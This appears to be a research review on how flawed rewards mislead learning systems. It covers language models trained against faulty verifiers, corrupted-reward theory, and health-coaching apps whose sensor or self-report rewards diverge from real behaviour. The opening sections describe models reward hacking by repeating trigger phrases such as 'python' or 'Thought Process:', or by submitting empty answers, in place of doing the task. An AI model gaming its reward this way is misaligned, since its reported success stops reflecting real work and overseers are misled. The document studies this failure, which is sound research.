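When the verifier rewarded the phrase "Reason step by", which comes from the prompt, the model ended up repeating the prompt without answering. "To the result" normally occurs in correct working, so the model kept doing sums while collecting reward for the phrase. "Add the first" was rarer, but it spread because it accompanied right answers. "Let me verify" was both rare and associated with wrong answers, so it died out, and the model learned arithmetic almost as well as it would have with a perfect verifier.

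The last case resembles the competition in Rad and colleagues' model, where the most common type of right answer crowds out the others. A right answer earns the same reward as a wrong answer containing the phrase, so if the phrase starts out rare, the model can learn correct arithmetic instead. How reliably the keyword earns a reward matters for the same reason. When "python" earned a reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it and training was close to ideal. At 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely.

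### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

A verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by only 3.4 points. Egashira and colleagues also report that a run with a very low initial false positive rate collapsed completely. The initial rate measures how often the model triggers the error before training, not whether training will make the trigger more common or what effect that would have.

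The same rule can affect models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python" during training, so the false positive rate stayed at 0 and it learned normally. Near-miss errors harmed it more than they harmed the base models. It was already good at getting close to the right answer, and training collapsed at every tolerance the researchers tried except the smallest, 0.01%, where it plateaued.

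Some patterns are also hard to exploit. When the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain length range, the false positive rate usually stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. A range around 300 did more harm, probably because the model's answers already tended towards that length.

Combining errors could help. When a version of the English rule took precedence over the "Certainly" rule, Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped producing the English keyword, so its training was only delayed. But OLMo collapsed completely under the same combination.

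Conditional advantage and initial frequency predict the outcome better than the error rate does, but designers can't easily use them as a test. Calculating conditional advantage requires the true verdicts, which designers normally have for a small sample at most. The result for "let me verify" also doesn't guarantee that rare triggers are safe, because even the rarest phrases in the experiment appeared in about one answer in 20, and single words followed the trend less consistently than phrases did.

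### Limits of the arithmetic experiments

Egashira and colleagues chose the errors and made them unusually simple. Each rule usually operated alone, and the keyword always worked in the main experiments. Real verifiers can have several interacting faults that depend on the problem as well as the answer. The experiments show that a pattern can cause collapse, but not how often real verifiers have one.

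The contrast between delay, plateau and collapse is still fairly robust within this task. It held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a larger model, OLMo3-32B, though the researchers trained that model for only 250 steps. The exact scores call for more caution, because some of the gain from training may reflect more consistent answers instead of better arithmetic. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered 20.6% of problems correctly at the sampling temperature used in training, and 53.3% at a lower temperature, which makes word choice less random.

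Training can also collapse because of errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that tended to accept phrases that typically open reasoning. When researchers trained a model against it, 94% of the outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. Leaky code tests, by contrast, inflated the reward without changing accuracy on new problems. The evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

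### The corrupted reward model

The theory of random errors has no counterpart for error patterns that a model can exploit under GRPO. Gupta and Joshi suggest starting from the older work of Everitt and colleagues, who model the problem for reinforcement learning in general.

Their model has a finite set of states, or situations, and a finite set of actions that move the learner between them. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, which the corruption function turns into the observed reward.

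Everitt and colleagues judge a learner by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it gets than it would if it knew the environment and followed the best policy. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret in any environment it might face.

The coaching app records exercise 39% of the time after A and 32.5% of the time after B. If the wristband recognises 90% of walks and 60% of rides, 50% of users exercise after B. If it recognises 90% of both, only about 32% do. The rewards are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell the cases apart from the rewards alone. Sending A in the first case lowers the share of users who exercise by 10 percentage points compared with sending B, and sending B in the second lowers it by about 8 compared with sending A.

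Everitt and colleagues' impossibility result generalises this. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which a true reward of *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. A learner behaves identically in both because it receives the same information. Over *t* steps, its true rewards in the two environments add up to *t*. If D is the largest difference in total true reward between the best and worst policies in any environment, the learner's regrets in that environment and its mirror image add up to D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more.

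The result depends on allowing every corruption function, which removes any connection between the observed and the true reward, so Everitt and colleagues do not find it surprising. It describes the worst case and does not show how likely that case is. The model also assumes that the learner always knows which state it is in, that the corruption function never changes, and that the learner observes a state's reward only while in that state.

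A second result shows that limiting the corruption may not be enough to prevent large losses. Even when at most a few states are corrupt, the learner can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common, there are environments in which one corrupt state has the highest observed reward but the lowest true reward, while another has the lowest observed reward but a true reward of 1. A learner that maximises observed reward settles in the wrong state. A learner that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward generally does the same, because it has no data on which states are corrupt. With 100 states at risk of corruption, either learner can lose 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

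Everitt and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a grid of 25 cells. Four cells had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt cell had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. After a million steps, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, had an average observed reward of 0.92 and an average true reward of 0.01. A learner that chose at random among cells with an observed reward of at least 0.8 also had an average observed reward of about 0.92, but its average true reward was 0.77. Random choice worked because good cells outnumbered the corrupt one. With a single good cell, the same threshold gave a true reward of only 0.05.

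A learner can avoid the impossibility result by checking a state's reward from other states. For instance, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is worth anything. If at most *q* states are corrupt, the learner can find every state's true reward as long as it can observe each one from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states. With more than 2*q* observations, most are certain to be correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets this condition only when no state is corrupt, because it observes each state's reward only from that state. The guarantee suits sensors that fail in particular places, but it does not cover a human evaluator who makes the same misjudgement wherever the learner asks.

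## Sensor-based rewards in health coaching

HeartSteps, LowSalt4Life 2 and Oralytics (an app that encourages people to brush their teeth well) each use a learning algorithm to decide when to send a message. The reward comes from a wristband, a toothbrush or the phone soon after the decision, rather than from asking users what they did.

| | HeartSteps V2 | Oralytics | LowSalt4Life 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
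| Target behaviour | Physical activity | Thorough, gentle toothbrushing | Choosing low-salt food |
| What the device records | Steps at the wrist | Brushing time and pressure | Use of the app |
| Reward | Logarithm of the steps in the next 30 minutes | Seconds of brushing without excess pressure, minus a charge for frequent messages | 1 if the participant uses the app within 30 minutes, otherwise 0 |
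| Decision | Whether to send an activity suggestion, five times a day | Whether to send a prompt, twice a day | Whether to send a notification on arrival at a grocery store or restaurant |
| What the reward misses | Activity without steps | Which teeth the user brushed | What the participant bought |

### HeartSteps

Each HeartSteps V2 user chooses five times of day, about two and a half hours apart, when the app may send a suggestion. The app sends nothing if its sensors indicate that the user might be driving. Otherwise, the algorithm estimates how much a suggestion would raise the reward in the current context and calculates the probability that this gain outweighs the harm to later rewards. It sends the suggestion with that probability, which the designers keep away from 0 and 1 so that researchers can analyse the data afterwards. The algorithm updates its estimates every night.

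Users tire of suggestions, which lowers later rewards. Liao and colleagues track this with a variable called *dosage*. At each decision time, the app multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the user has received any suggestion since the previous decision. One suggestion's effect on the dosage therefore halves in just under three days. The algorithm uses the dosage to estimate how much another suggestion would reduce future step counts.

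The algorithm compares the reward from sending a suggestion with the reward from not sending one. Because the reward is a logarithm of the step count, the wristband's false steps shrink a suggestion's measured benefit even when the same number are recorded in both cases. Suppose a suggestion raises a user's real steps in the next half hour from 200 to 400, both at midday and after dinner (invented numbers). At midday, the reward rises by ln(400/200) = 0.69. After dinner, the user also does the washing-up, which adds 300 false steps with or without the suggestion, so the reward rises by only ln(700/500) = 0.34. If the estimated harm to later rewards is 0.5, the app will usually send the midday suggestion and hold back the evening one, although both would add 200 real steps.

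A tracker that misses a fixed share of steps doesn't affect the change in the logarithm. If it records half of all steps, the midday count rises from 100 to 200 instead of from 200 to 400, and the logarithm still rises by 0.69. If the reward is the plain step count, the steps added by washing-up cancel out, since 700 − 500 equals 400 − 200, but a tracker that records half of all steps halves the apparent benefit.

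The clearest results come from the first HeartSteps trial, which had no learning algorithm. The trial followed 44 adults for six weeks and randomized, up to five times a day, whether they received a suggestion (*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, 2019). On average, suggestions increased steps over the next 30 minutes, and suggestions to walk had a larger effect than suggestions to break up sitting (*Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*, 2024). Liao and colleagues report that the effect shrank the longer people were in the study. A 30-minute window can therefore pick up a response to a suggestion, but the trial could not test whether an algorithm learns well from that response.

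Later studies do little to answer that question. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (2025) analyses data from 38 participants in the 90-day V2 study and 44 in the 270-day V3 study. It covers a different part of the app, the prompts to stand up and move around, and a data storage problem complicated the analysis. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes ADAPT, a three-month HeartSteps trial that sends cardiac rehabilitation patients activity suggestions at random with a probability of 0.5. The researchers use its data to build a simulator and set the starting estimates of a learning algorithm for a forthcoming trial.

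A simulator that treats the wristband's step counts as real steps can't be used to measure the harm caused by sensor errors. Participants' answers to a pre-trial questionnaire about their physical activity might help as a second source of information, though they contain errors too. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) points out that earlier HeartSteps simulators ignored this questionnaire.

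Future versions of HeartSteps need not use step counts in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) lists three possible components: later step counts, people's feelings about physical activity, and their engagement with the app. Measuring feelings would require asking users. Rewarding engagement would have the same weakness as LowSalt4Life 2, where people can use the app without changing their behaviour.

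### Does learning from step counts increase activity?

The largest test so far is a separate trial by Google. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users in the United States to four groups for 60 days. One group received no messages. The other three received messages from the same set of 155, which the app selected at random for one group, by fixed rules based on a survey for another, and with a learning algorithm for the third. The table shows how many more daily steps the learning group gained than each other group, compared with the month before the trial.

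| Learning algorithm compared with | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | +296 (p = 0.0002) | +210 (p = 0.012) |
| Random messages | +218 (p = 0.005) | +147 (p = 0.076) |
| Fixed rules | +238 (p = 0.002) | +135 (p = 0.098) |

None of the four second-month comparisons that made up the trial's primary endpoint was statistically significant, although the first-month results look good for the algorithm. Two of the four compared the learning algorithm with random messages and with fixed rules. The significant second-month gain over no messages was not among the four and amounts to about 4% of the participants' pre-trial average of 5,618 steps a day.

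The trial also measured success with Fitbit step counts alone. A Fitbit records steps only while someone wears it, so a message can raise the count by getting people to wear the device more. A person who takes 6,000 steps a day would gain 210 recorded steps if the device captured 3.5 percentage points more of them. As a proxy for wearing the device, Lee and colleagues analysed only participants who recorded 500 or more steps on at least seven days in every month. This threshold excludes people who didn't wear the Fitbit, but it would not detect a change from wearing it most of the day to wearing it all day.

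From the month before the trial to the second month, average daily steps rose by only 63 more in the group with random messages than among people without messages. That difference could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that messages in general had a large effect on how much people wore the device. A learner could still favour the particular messages that make people put the device on, because step counts cannot distinguish more wear from more walking.

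### Oralytics and the charge for messages

Oralytics users brush with an electric toothbrush that senses duration and pressure. About an hour before their usual morning and evening brushing times, the algorithm decides whether to send a prompt. Trella, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2023), define the quality of a brushing session as

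Q = min(B − P, 180)

where B is the brushing time in seconds and P is the number of seconds with too much pressure. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds, 20 of them too hard, scores 110. The cap is there to stop the algorithm from encouraging over-brushing. It is loose, however, because dentists recommend 120 seconds. Getting a user from 120 to 180 seconds earns as much as getting someone who would not have brushed at all to brush for a minute.

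The algorithm's reward is Q minus a charge:

R = Q − C

C is 0 if the algorithm sends no message. If it sends one, two penalties may apply. The first applies if the user has recently brushed well, averaging more than 111 seconds, and has received messages at more than about half of recent decision times. The second applies if the user has received messages at more than about 80% of recent decision times, however well they brush. Brushing time and message frequency are both averages over the past week that give more weight to recent days.

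Suppose each penalty is 40 seconds (an invented figure). If a good brusher has received messages 60% of the time, one penalty applies, and a message is worth sending only if it lengthens brushing by more than 40 seconds. If they have received messages 90% of the time, both penalties apply, and the message must add more than 80 seconds.

Trella and colleagues call R a *surrogate reward* and judge the algorithm by Q, so the reward deliberately differs from the target. They expect that a message never worsens the next brushing session, but that too many messages annoy users and make later messages less effective. A bandit algorithm considers only the immediate reward, so using Q alone would not discourage frequent messages. An algorithm that planned ahead would send a message only if the immediate gain exceeded the loss in future rewards. The penalty in R roughly approximates that loss. Unlike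 the HeartSteps dosage, which depends only on past suggestions, the penalty also depends on how well the user has been brushing.

The size of the penalty for sending messages rests on limited evidence. The team had brushing records from two earlier studies, with 32 and 13 users, and neither study sent any messages. The records therefore couldn't show how people respond to prompts, so the team chose the size of the penalties by testing them in simulations with assumed effects. If the penalty is too high, the algorithm withholds messages that would have helped.

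Q also omits coverage, meaning how much of the mouth a user brushes. The registry entry for the first trial, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, lists coverage as a component of the recommended routine, along with frequency and duration. Without it, a user who spends two minutes on the front teeth can score as well as one who brushes all their teeth. In the two earlier studies, 38% and 48% of sessions had no recorded brushing, but using another toothbrush would leave the same record as not brushing.

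### Oralytics in use

The first trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024, and its 79 participants each took part for 70 days. The brushing data came from the toothbrush company's system, so the algorithm had little control over how the data were processed and stored (*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024)). An engineering fault made seven participants' data unusable (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024)).

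Other faults occurred during the trial, including two server outages that affected 23 and 24 participants. To prepare for such faults, the team had the server create a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days every morning, so a phone that missed an update could follow the previous schedule. The algorithm stored incomplete data points but did not learn from them, so a failed connection did not count as a failure to brush.

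Each week the algorithm used everyone's data to update a single shared model of when prompts help. To check whether the model had learned something real, Trella and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times for each of 16 situations, with no benefit from prompts in that situation, and compared the simulated estimates with those from the actual trial.

Evening prompts appeared to help people who had averaged about 28 seconds of brushing, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. Morning prompts appeared not to help people who averaged about 100 seconds, had received prompts 45% of the time and had opened the app. Both patterns were stronger than chance produced in the simulations. The model also seemed to have learned that morning prompts help poor brushers who had received prompts 45% of the time, but simulations in which those prompts had no benefit produced a similar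 pattern.

The second result may partly reflect the penalties for sending messages. Under the 2023 design, neither penalty would apply at 100 seconds of brushing and a 45% prompt rate. But the shared model is linear in recent brushing and recent prompts, so penalties on slightly better brushers who receive slightly more prompts can also lower the estimated surrogate reward of prompts for this group. That estimate may be low even if prompts still lengthen brushing a little.

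Trella and colleagues left the main analysis of brushing outcomes to later work. The first trial gave Oralytics to everyone, so it had no untreated group, but a second trial includes one. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, an entry on a trial listing site, gives an enrolment of 230 people and a trial period of January 2026 to September 2027. All participants use the electronic toothbrush and app to record brushing, but only one group receives personalised coaching.

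### LowSalt4Life 2 and the 30-minute window

LowSalt4Life 2 has the widest gap between reward and target behaviour. Gonzalez and colleagues rejected self-reports and also ruled out laboratory measures of sodium, because the algorithm needs a result soon after each decision. Their 30-minute window for app use is a compromise between missing late responses and counting unrelated app use.

A participant may open the app to look for a low-salt dish, or only because they tapped the notification. If a notification leads 20 of every 100 participants to open the app without changing what anyone eats, the average reward still rises by 0.20. This error is systematic because it depends on the learner's action, and it biases the learner toward sending notifications.

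Once participants form a habit, the error reverses. Suppose that in the first month a notification raises low-salt choices from 30 to 50 per 100 visits, and app openings from 10 to 40. By the sixth month, it raises choices from 60 to 70, but openings only from 5 to 8. The real benefit has halved, while the benefit measured by the reward has fallen by 90%. These numbers are invented, but Gonzalez and colleagues expect a change in this direction in the final month.

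The timetable limits the damage. During the first two months, the app sends a notification on 80% of arrivals. The algorithm then learns a policy for some of the participants and updates it once more after four months. At two to four arrivals a week, each person contributes only about 17 to 35 decisions before the algorithm first learns a policy. Visits in a participant's sixth month come too late to change that person's notifications, but they could still affect people who joined later, because the algorithm also learns from data across participants.

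The same timetable makes the trial a poor test of the learned policy. The trial had 200 participants in each of its two main groups, according to *Patient and Clinician Attitudes Toward Mobile Health Apps*. Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *LowSalt4Life a mobile application to reduce sodium intake and blood pressure*, lists the trial as completed and places its primary and secondary outcomes in the first two months, before the learned policy begins. Those outcomes can show whether notifications help, but not whether learning from app use improves the notifications. Gonzalez and colleagues plan to examine the proxy itself after the trial.

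Their choice of reference measure will matter, because a proxy that agrees with one measure might not agree with another. In an eight-week pilot of the first version, *Effects of a Novel Contextual Just-In-Time Mobile App Intervention (LowSalt4Life)*, the app group reduced its sodium intake more than the control group did, according to estimates from single urine samples and a food questionnaire. Full 24-hour urine collections and 24-hour dietary recall showed no statistically significant difference, though the pilot may have been too small to detect one.

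A reward based on an accurate app log can still create the wrong incentive. *Automated Personalized Goal Setting for Individual Exercise Behavior* (Caro, 2025) describes a planned trial in which an algorithm selects one of three workout difficulties and an app tracks whether users complete the workout. Suppose users finish 80% of easy 15-minute workouts and 60% of hard 30-minute ones. Easy workouts then average 12 completed minutes per assignment, and hard ones average 18. If every completed workout earns the same reward, the algorithm will still learn to assign the easy ones.

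### Errors in the context instead of the reward

A learner can also use a classifier to infer the user's situation before it acts. In *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability*, Karine, Klasnja and colleagues (2023) simulated a walking app whose users are either stressed or not stressed at each decision. The app can send nothing, a general message, or a message tailored to one of the two states. A simulated stress classifier was wrong in 10% to 41% of cases, depending on the noise in its sensor.

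This error affected only the context the learner received. Its reward was the simulated user's exact step count. With enough training, such a learner can still find the policy that produces the most steps given the context it receives, whereas an error in the reward can lead it to select a worse message.

In the simulation, a message tailored to the correct state adds up to 200 steps and a general message up to 50. A message tailored to the wrong state adds none and raises the risk that the user abandons the app. Three such mistakes in a row are enough to make a new user quit, which ends the episode. Otherwise an episode lasts 50 decisions. Users also respond less after many messages and recover when the app sends nothing.

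Karine and colleagues compared learners that received only the more likely label, such as "stressed", with learners that received its probability. The label is the same whether its probability is 51% or 99%. They tested two standard algorithms: DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy directly. The table shows how many more steps per episode each algorithm gained when given probabilities instead of labels.

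| Stress classifier's error rate | DQN | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +483 | +282 |
| 17% | +763 | +515 |
| 27% | +518 | +220 |
| 31% | +320 | +99 |
| 41% | +51 (not significant) | −26 (not significant) |

DQN gained about 3,000 steps per episode when it was given the user's true state. With labels alone, both algorithms lost about half their reward at an error rate of around 40%.

Probabilities helped because they let the learner hold back when the user's state was uncertain, which reduced the risk of losing the user. Sending a tailored message is still better for the next step count. If the likelier state has probability *p*, a message tailored to it adds 200*p* steps on average before any loss of responsiveness. Since *p* is at least 0.5, that is at least 100 steps, compared with 50 from a general message. REINFORCE learned to send nothing in many uncertain cases when given probabilities,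 but with only labels it sent more tailored messages and more users quit. At 41% error, the probabilities carried too little information to help.

The learner also needs a measure of how tired the user is of messages. When Karine and colleagues hid users' responsiveness and risk of quitting from the learner, DQN's reward fell from about 3,000 steps to 1,500, even with error-free data on stress, while REINFORCE's fell much less. Real apps cannot sense these states either, so HeartSteps and Oralytics estimate burden from past messages.

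The simulation gave its learners far more practice than a real app would. Even DQN trained for 1,000 episodes, whereas a HeartSteps V2 user provides at most 450 decisions in 90 days. The researchers also ran each experiment only three times and describe the results as upper bounds. The advantage of probabilities may therefore be smaller in practice.

In HeartSteps, one wristband can cause errors in both the context and the reward. The context includes steps in the 30 minutes before a decision, and steps in the 30 minutes after it determine the reward. If the wristband counts arm movements as steps, washing dishes just before a decision can make the user look already active, while washing them just after can make a suggestion look successful.

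### Which tracker errors can bias a reward

Differences in tracking accuracy between activities matter most when the algorithm chooses among messages that lead to different activities. Some of the trackers that Dorn and colleagues tested missed far more cycling than walking, so an algorithm that selects from a varied set of messages, as in PEARL, could wrongly rank a walking message above a cycling message. The HeartSteps V2 algorithm decides only whether to send a suggestion, so the bias would make suggestions seem less effective in situations where users respond by cycling. If a user responds to suggestions at commuting times by cycling home, the tracker records few steps, and the algorithm may stop sending suggestions at those times.

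When a learner pools data from many wearers, differences between them can affect which message it chooses. The walking classifier described earlier missed most very slow treadmill walking, so very slow walkers could receive much less credit for the same effort. Suppose half of an app's users walk slowly and half briskly, and the reward is the plain step count. Message A adds 300 real steps for slow walkers and 100 for brisk ones, an average of 200. Message B adds 100 and 200, an average of 150. If the tracker records only 40% of the slow walkers' steps, the recorded averages are 110 for A and 120 for B, and the app learns to send B to everyone.

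HeartSteps V2 is less exposed to this because it learns from each participant's own history, and the logarithm in its reward removes any error that scales all of a person's steps equally. But each user provides little data to learn from, so Oralytics pools data across users. In simulations based on its first trial, however, pooling raised average brushing quality only slightly, from 69.4 seconds with separate learning to 69.7 seconds.

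Daily life can also produce errors that do not appear in controlled tests. Dorn and colleagues tested trackers on 15-minute trials of a known activity, whereas a HeartSteps reward covers half an hour in which the user may walk to a bus, stand on it and then cook dinner. Studies in daily life include such mixed activity, but their reference measures are often weaker. Pesola and colleagues, for example, had to check their thigh sensor against children's self-reported travel logs.

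## How people's self-reports mislead a learning system

Sensors can't measure some of the things a coaching app might reward, such as how users feel about exercise, so the app has to ask. A system that learns from the answers can be misled by users' honest mistakes. If an answer affects what happens to the user, some users will choose the one that gets them the result they want.

### Errors in honest reports

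People can misreport exercise by accident, such as by forgetting a walk or remembering an hour at the gym as a full hour of exercise. They may also round up to look good.

*Validation of Ecological Momentary Assessment With Reference to Accelerometer Data* (Noh, Im and colleagues, 2025) compared people's reports of their activity with data from a motion sensor worn at the waist. In 2015, 235 adults in Seoul took part for one or two weeks and reported their activity in three ways. They filled in a questionnaire about a typical week and kept a paper diary that covered every 15 minutes of the day for six days. On one weekday and one weekend day, they also received text messages every two hours asking for their main activity of the past 30 minutes.

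The sensor recorded an average of 104 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a day, compared with 146 minutes from the questionnaire, 147 from the diary and 194 from the text messages. Forgetting can hardly explain the text-message figure, since participants were reporting on the previous half hour. One possible reason is that someone who walked for 20 of those 30 minutes would name walking as the main activity and be counted as active for all 30. The sensor may also account for part of the gap, because participants took it off to swim and waist sensors record little of the effort in cycling.

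Reports by text message nevertheless tracked the sensor's step counts more closely than the questionnaire did. Among the 94 people who took part twice, the standardised coefficient (how many standard deviations the step count rises when the report rises by one standard deviation) was 0.39 for both the text messages and the diary, and 0.28 for the questionnaire. How closely reports track activity matters more to a learner than the average overstatement, because if users add 90 minutes to their report whichever message the learner sends them, the extra minutes cancel when it compares messages.

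How much people overstate their activity can depend heavily on the questionnaire. In *Comparative validation of the IPAQ and the 7-Day PAR*, 159 women with breast cancer averaged 175 minutes of activity a week by accelerometer. The 63 who answered the 7-Day Physical Activity Recall overstated their activity by 22 minutes on average, which was not significantly different from zero. The 96 who answered the International Physical Activity Questionnaire overstated theirs by 257 minutes on average. Their median overstatement was only 130 minutes, because a few very high answers pulled up the average. One woman reported about 30 hours more than her accelerometer recorded. With a hundred users per message, a single answer like hers would add 18 minutes to a message's average. Taking the logarithm of the reported minutes, as HeartSteps does with steps, would reduce the influence of such an answer.

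The gap between reported and measured activity also depends on how researchers convert the sensor's data into minutes. *Physical Activity and Self-Determination towards Exercise among Esports Athletes* found that players overstated moderate and vigorous activity by 26 minutes a day when the accelerometer total included only bouts of at least ten minutes, and by 15 minutes when it included one-minute bouts.

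Two studies suggest that people who report more activity also exaggerate more. In *Convergent validity of commonly used questions assessing physical activity and sedentary time*, Swedish heart attack patients' answers agreed with the accelerometer in only 12% to 30% of cases, and patients who rated themselves as highly active overstated the most. Sorting patients by their own rating makes this pattern look stronger, because patients who overstate are more likely to land in the high group. *A Web-Based, Time-Use App To Assess Children's Movement Behaviors* partly avoided this problem by sorting children by the average of their diary and accelerometer totals. The least active children tended to underreport exercise, and overreporting became more common as activity rose.

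If reports exaggerate real differences in this way, the better message still scores higher, but its advantage looks larger than it is. A system that subtracts a fixed penalty for each message, as Oralytics does, would then send too many. Random classifier errors make the advantage look smaller than it is, so the system would send too few.

### When honest errors change the learner's choice

An honest reporting error can reverse the ranking of two messages if its size depends on the message. Suppose one message comes from the app and another is signed with the name of the user's doctor. Most patients don't want to disappoint their doctor, so the second message may increase reported exercise more than actual exercise. The comparisons above can't show how large this effect is because they measure the total gap between report and sensor, which both poor memory and the wish to look good can widen.

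The accuracy of self-reports can also vary with the situation. Noh and colleagues found that text-message reports agreed better with the reference measures on weekdays than at weekends. An app that learned from such reports would have less reliable data on which messages work at weekends.

The WalkIT Arizona trial shows how hard it is to tell whether an intervention has changed behaviour or only people's reports of it. In *Effects of Goal Type and Reinforcement Type on Self-Reported Domain-Specific Walking*, McEntee, Cantley and colleagues analysed questionnaires from the trial's 512 inactive adults. Half had a fixed goal of 30 active minutes a day, and half had an adaptive goal based on their last nine days of accelerometer data. According to the accelerometer, people with adaptive goals were more likely to do any sustained activity on a given day. Yet among participants who reported some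 leisure walking, those with adaptive goals reported 17% fewer minutes of it.

A learner rewarded for reported minutes might therefore choose fixed goals, while one rewarded for active days on the accelerometer would choose adaptive ones. But the two measures cover different activity, since the accelerometer also picks up exercise other than leisure walking. The 17% figure also includes reports from before the goals began, and the gap did not change significantly over the year, so the figure is weak evidence that the goals affected how people walked or how they reported it.

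Missing answers are a separate problem. In WalkIT, 24% of participants lacked at least one self-report. Noh and colleagues discarded 1,075 of their 4,408 text-message records (24%), either because a participant had answered too few messages that day or because a value was missing or impossible to categorise.

Suppose the coaching app asks users each evening whether they exercised, and everyone who answers tells the truth. As before, 40% of users exercise after message A and 50% after message B. Users answer 80% of the time when they have exercised and 40% of the time when they haven't. Of every 1,000 users who receive A, 320 report exercise and 240 report none, so 57% of the answers are positive. For B, the counts are 400 and 200, so 67% are positive. Both percentages overstate how many users exercised, but B still scores higher than A.

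Now suppose that A ends with a cheerful "Can't wait to hear how it went!" and idle users are so reluctant to disappoint it that only 20% of them reply. The app receives 320 positive and 120 negative answers, so A scores 73% and beats B. Treating silence as inactivity would put B ahead, with 40% to A's 32%. But that rule would fail if only 60% of the cyclists answered after B because the others were still riding. B's score would then fall to 30%, below A's.

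Asking users about their behaviour can also change it. A user who expects a question at nine o'clock may go for a walk at half past eight to be able to say yes. The answer is true, but the system credits the message with a walk that the question partly caused. If the question prompts equally many walks after messages A and B, their ranking does not change. But if the app stops asking once it has learned which message to send, the extra walks may stop too, leaving users walking less than the designer expected.

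### A discount for reported activity

Strategic reporting can produce larger errors, because the message may give users a reason to report something false. In an invented example, users receive either a plain reminder or a message that mentions a discount for users who report activity. After either message, 40% of users are active, and all of them report it. Inactive users falsely report activity 10% of the time after the plain reminder and 40% of the time after the discount message.

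| Per 1,000 users | Plain message | Discount message |
|---|---|---|
| Truly active | 400 | 400 |
| Inactive but reporting activity | 60 | 240 |
| Total reporting activity | 460 | 640 |

Reported activity is therefore 64% for the discount message and 46% for the other. After each message has been sent 100 times, the discount message has a more than 99% chance of looking better, so the learner soon sends it almost every time. If the learner starts by sending both equally often, reported activity rises from 55% to 64% during training, while true activity stays at 40%, and 240 of every 640 discounts go to people who did not exercise.

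As in the cycling example, Youden's J differs between the messages. It is 0.9 for the plain message and 0.6 for the discount message. If a share *p* of users are truly active after the discount message, its score is 0.6 × *p* + 0.40. The plain message scores 0.46, so the learner favors the discount message whenever more than 10% of users are truly active after it. Even a discount message that cut the share of truly active users from 40% to 15% would score 0.49, and the learner would still choose it.

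The users in this example want the discount and don't care what the app learns. The app has no representation of lying. It influences what users report only because the message that leads to more false reports also earns more reward.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study this situation as *strategic classification*, after a 2016 paper of that name by Hardt and colleagues. A designer chooses a rule that grants people something they want, such as a loan. People learn the rule and may then change the information it uses. A person whose true information is *x* presents whichever *y* gives the largest value of

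benefit(*y*) − cost(*x*, *y*)

where the benefit is what the rule grants to someone who presents *y*, and the cost is what it takes to present *y* when the truth is *x*. The designer wants a rule that is accurate after people have responded to it. A rule fitted to honest data may not be.

Suppose an insurer gives a $5 discount to anyone who reports at least 150 minutes of exercise a week, and users would pay ten cents per false minute to avoid the guilt or fear of being caught. For 50 false minutes, that amount reaches $5, the whole discount, so users will add fewer than 50 minutes if that gets them to 150. Everyone who exercised for more than 100 minutes therefore qualifies.

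An insurer who anticipates this can raise the threshold to 200 minutes. Users who exercised for more than 150 minutes will then report at least 200, exaggerating if they need to, and those who exercised less won't find it worthwhile, so the discount goes to almost exactly the people the insurer intended. But many of them now have to lie to get it, because someone who exercised for 170 minutes and reports 170 doesn't qualify.

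The correction also depends on everyone being equally reluctant to lie. If half the users feel no guilt and fear no audit, they will claim 200 minutes as readily as 150. Raising the threshold then excludes honest people, while the liars still qualify.

People can also respond by doing what the designer wants. If a user would rather walk an extra minute than invent one, a discount will produce more walking. The coaching example assumed that true activity stayed at 40%, but a real discount could raise both exercise and false reports. The learner receives only the total, so it can't determine how much of each the discount produced.

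### Users who steer a recommender

Unlike borrowers, who want a loan whether or not the bank would be right to grant it, listeners on a music service usually want the service to judge their taste correctly. But they too may act to influence what the algorithm infers. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas et al., 2024) gives the example of someone who would enjoy a cat video but skips it to avoid weeks of cat videos. In the paper's model, a *naive* user picks the response with the highest immediate value, while a *strategic* user picks the one with the highest total value over all future recommendations. A recommender that assumes users are naive would conclude that this person dislikes cat videos.

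To test whether people behave strategically, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 participants, 657 of whom remained in the analysis. At the start, they told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the music people like in general. Each participant then listened to two five-minute sessions of randomly chosen songs. Before the second session, some participants also read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest were told neither.

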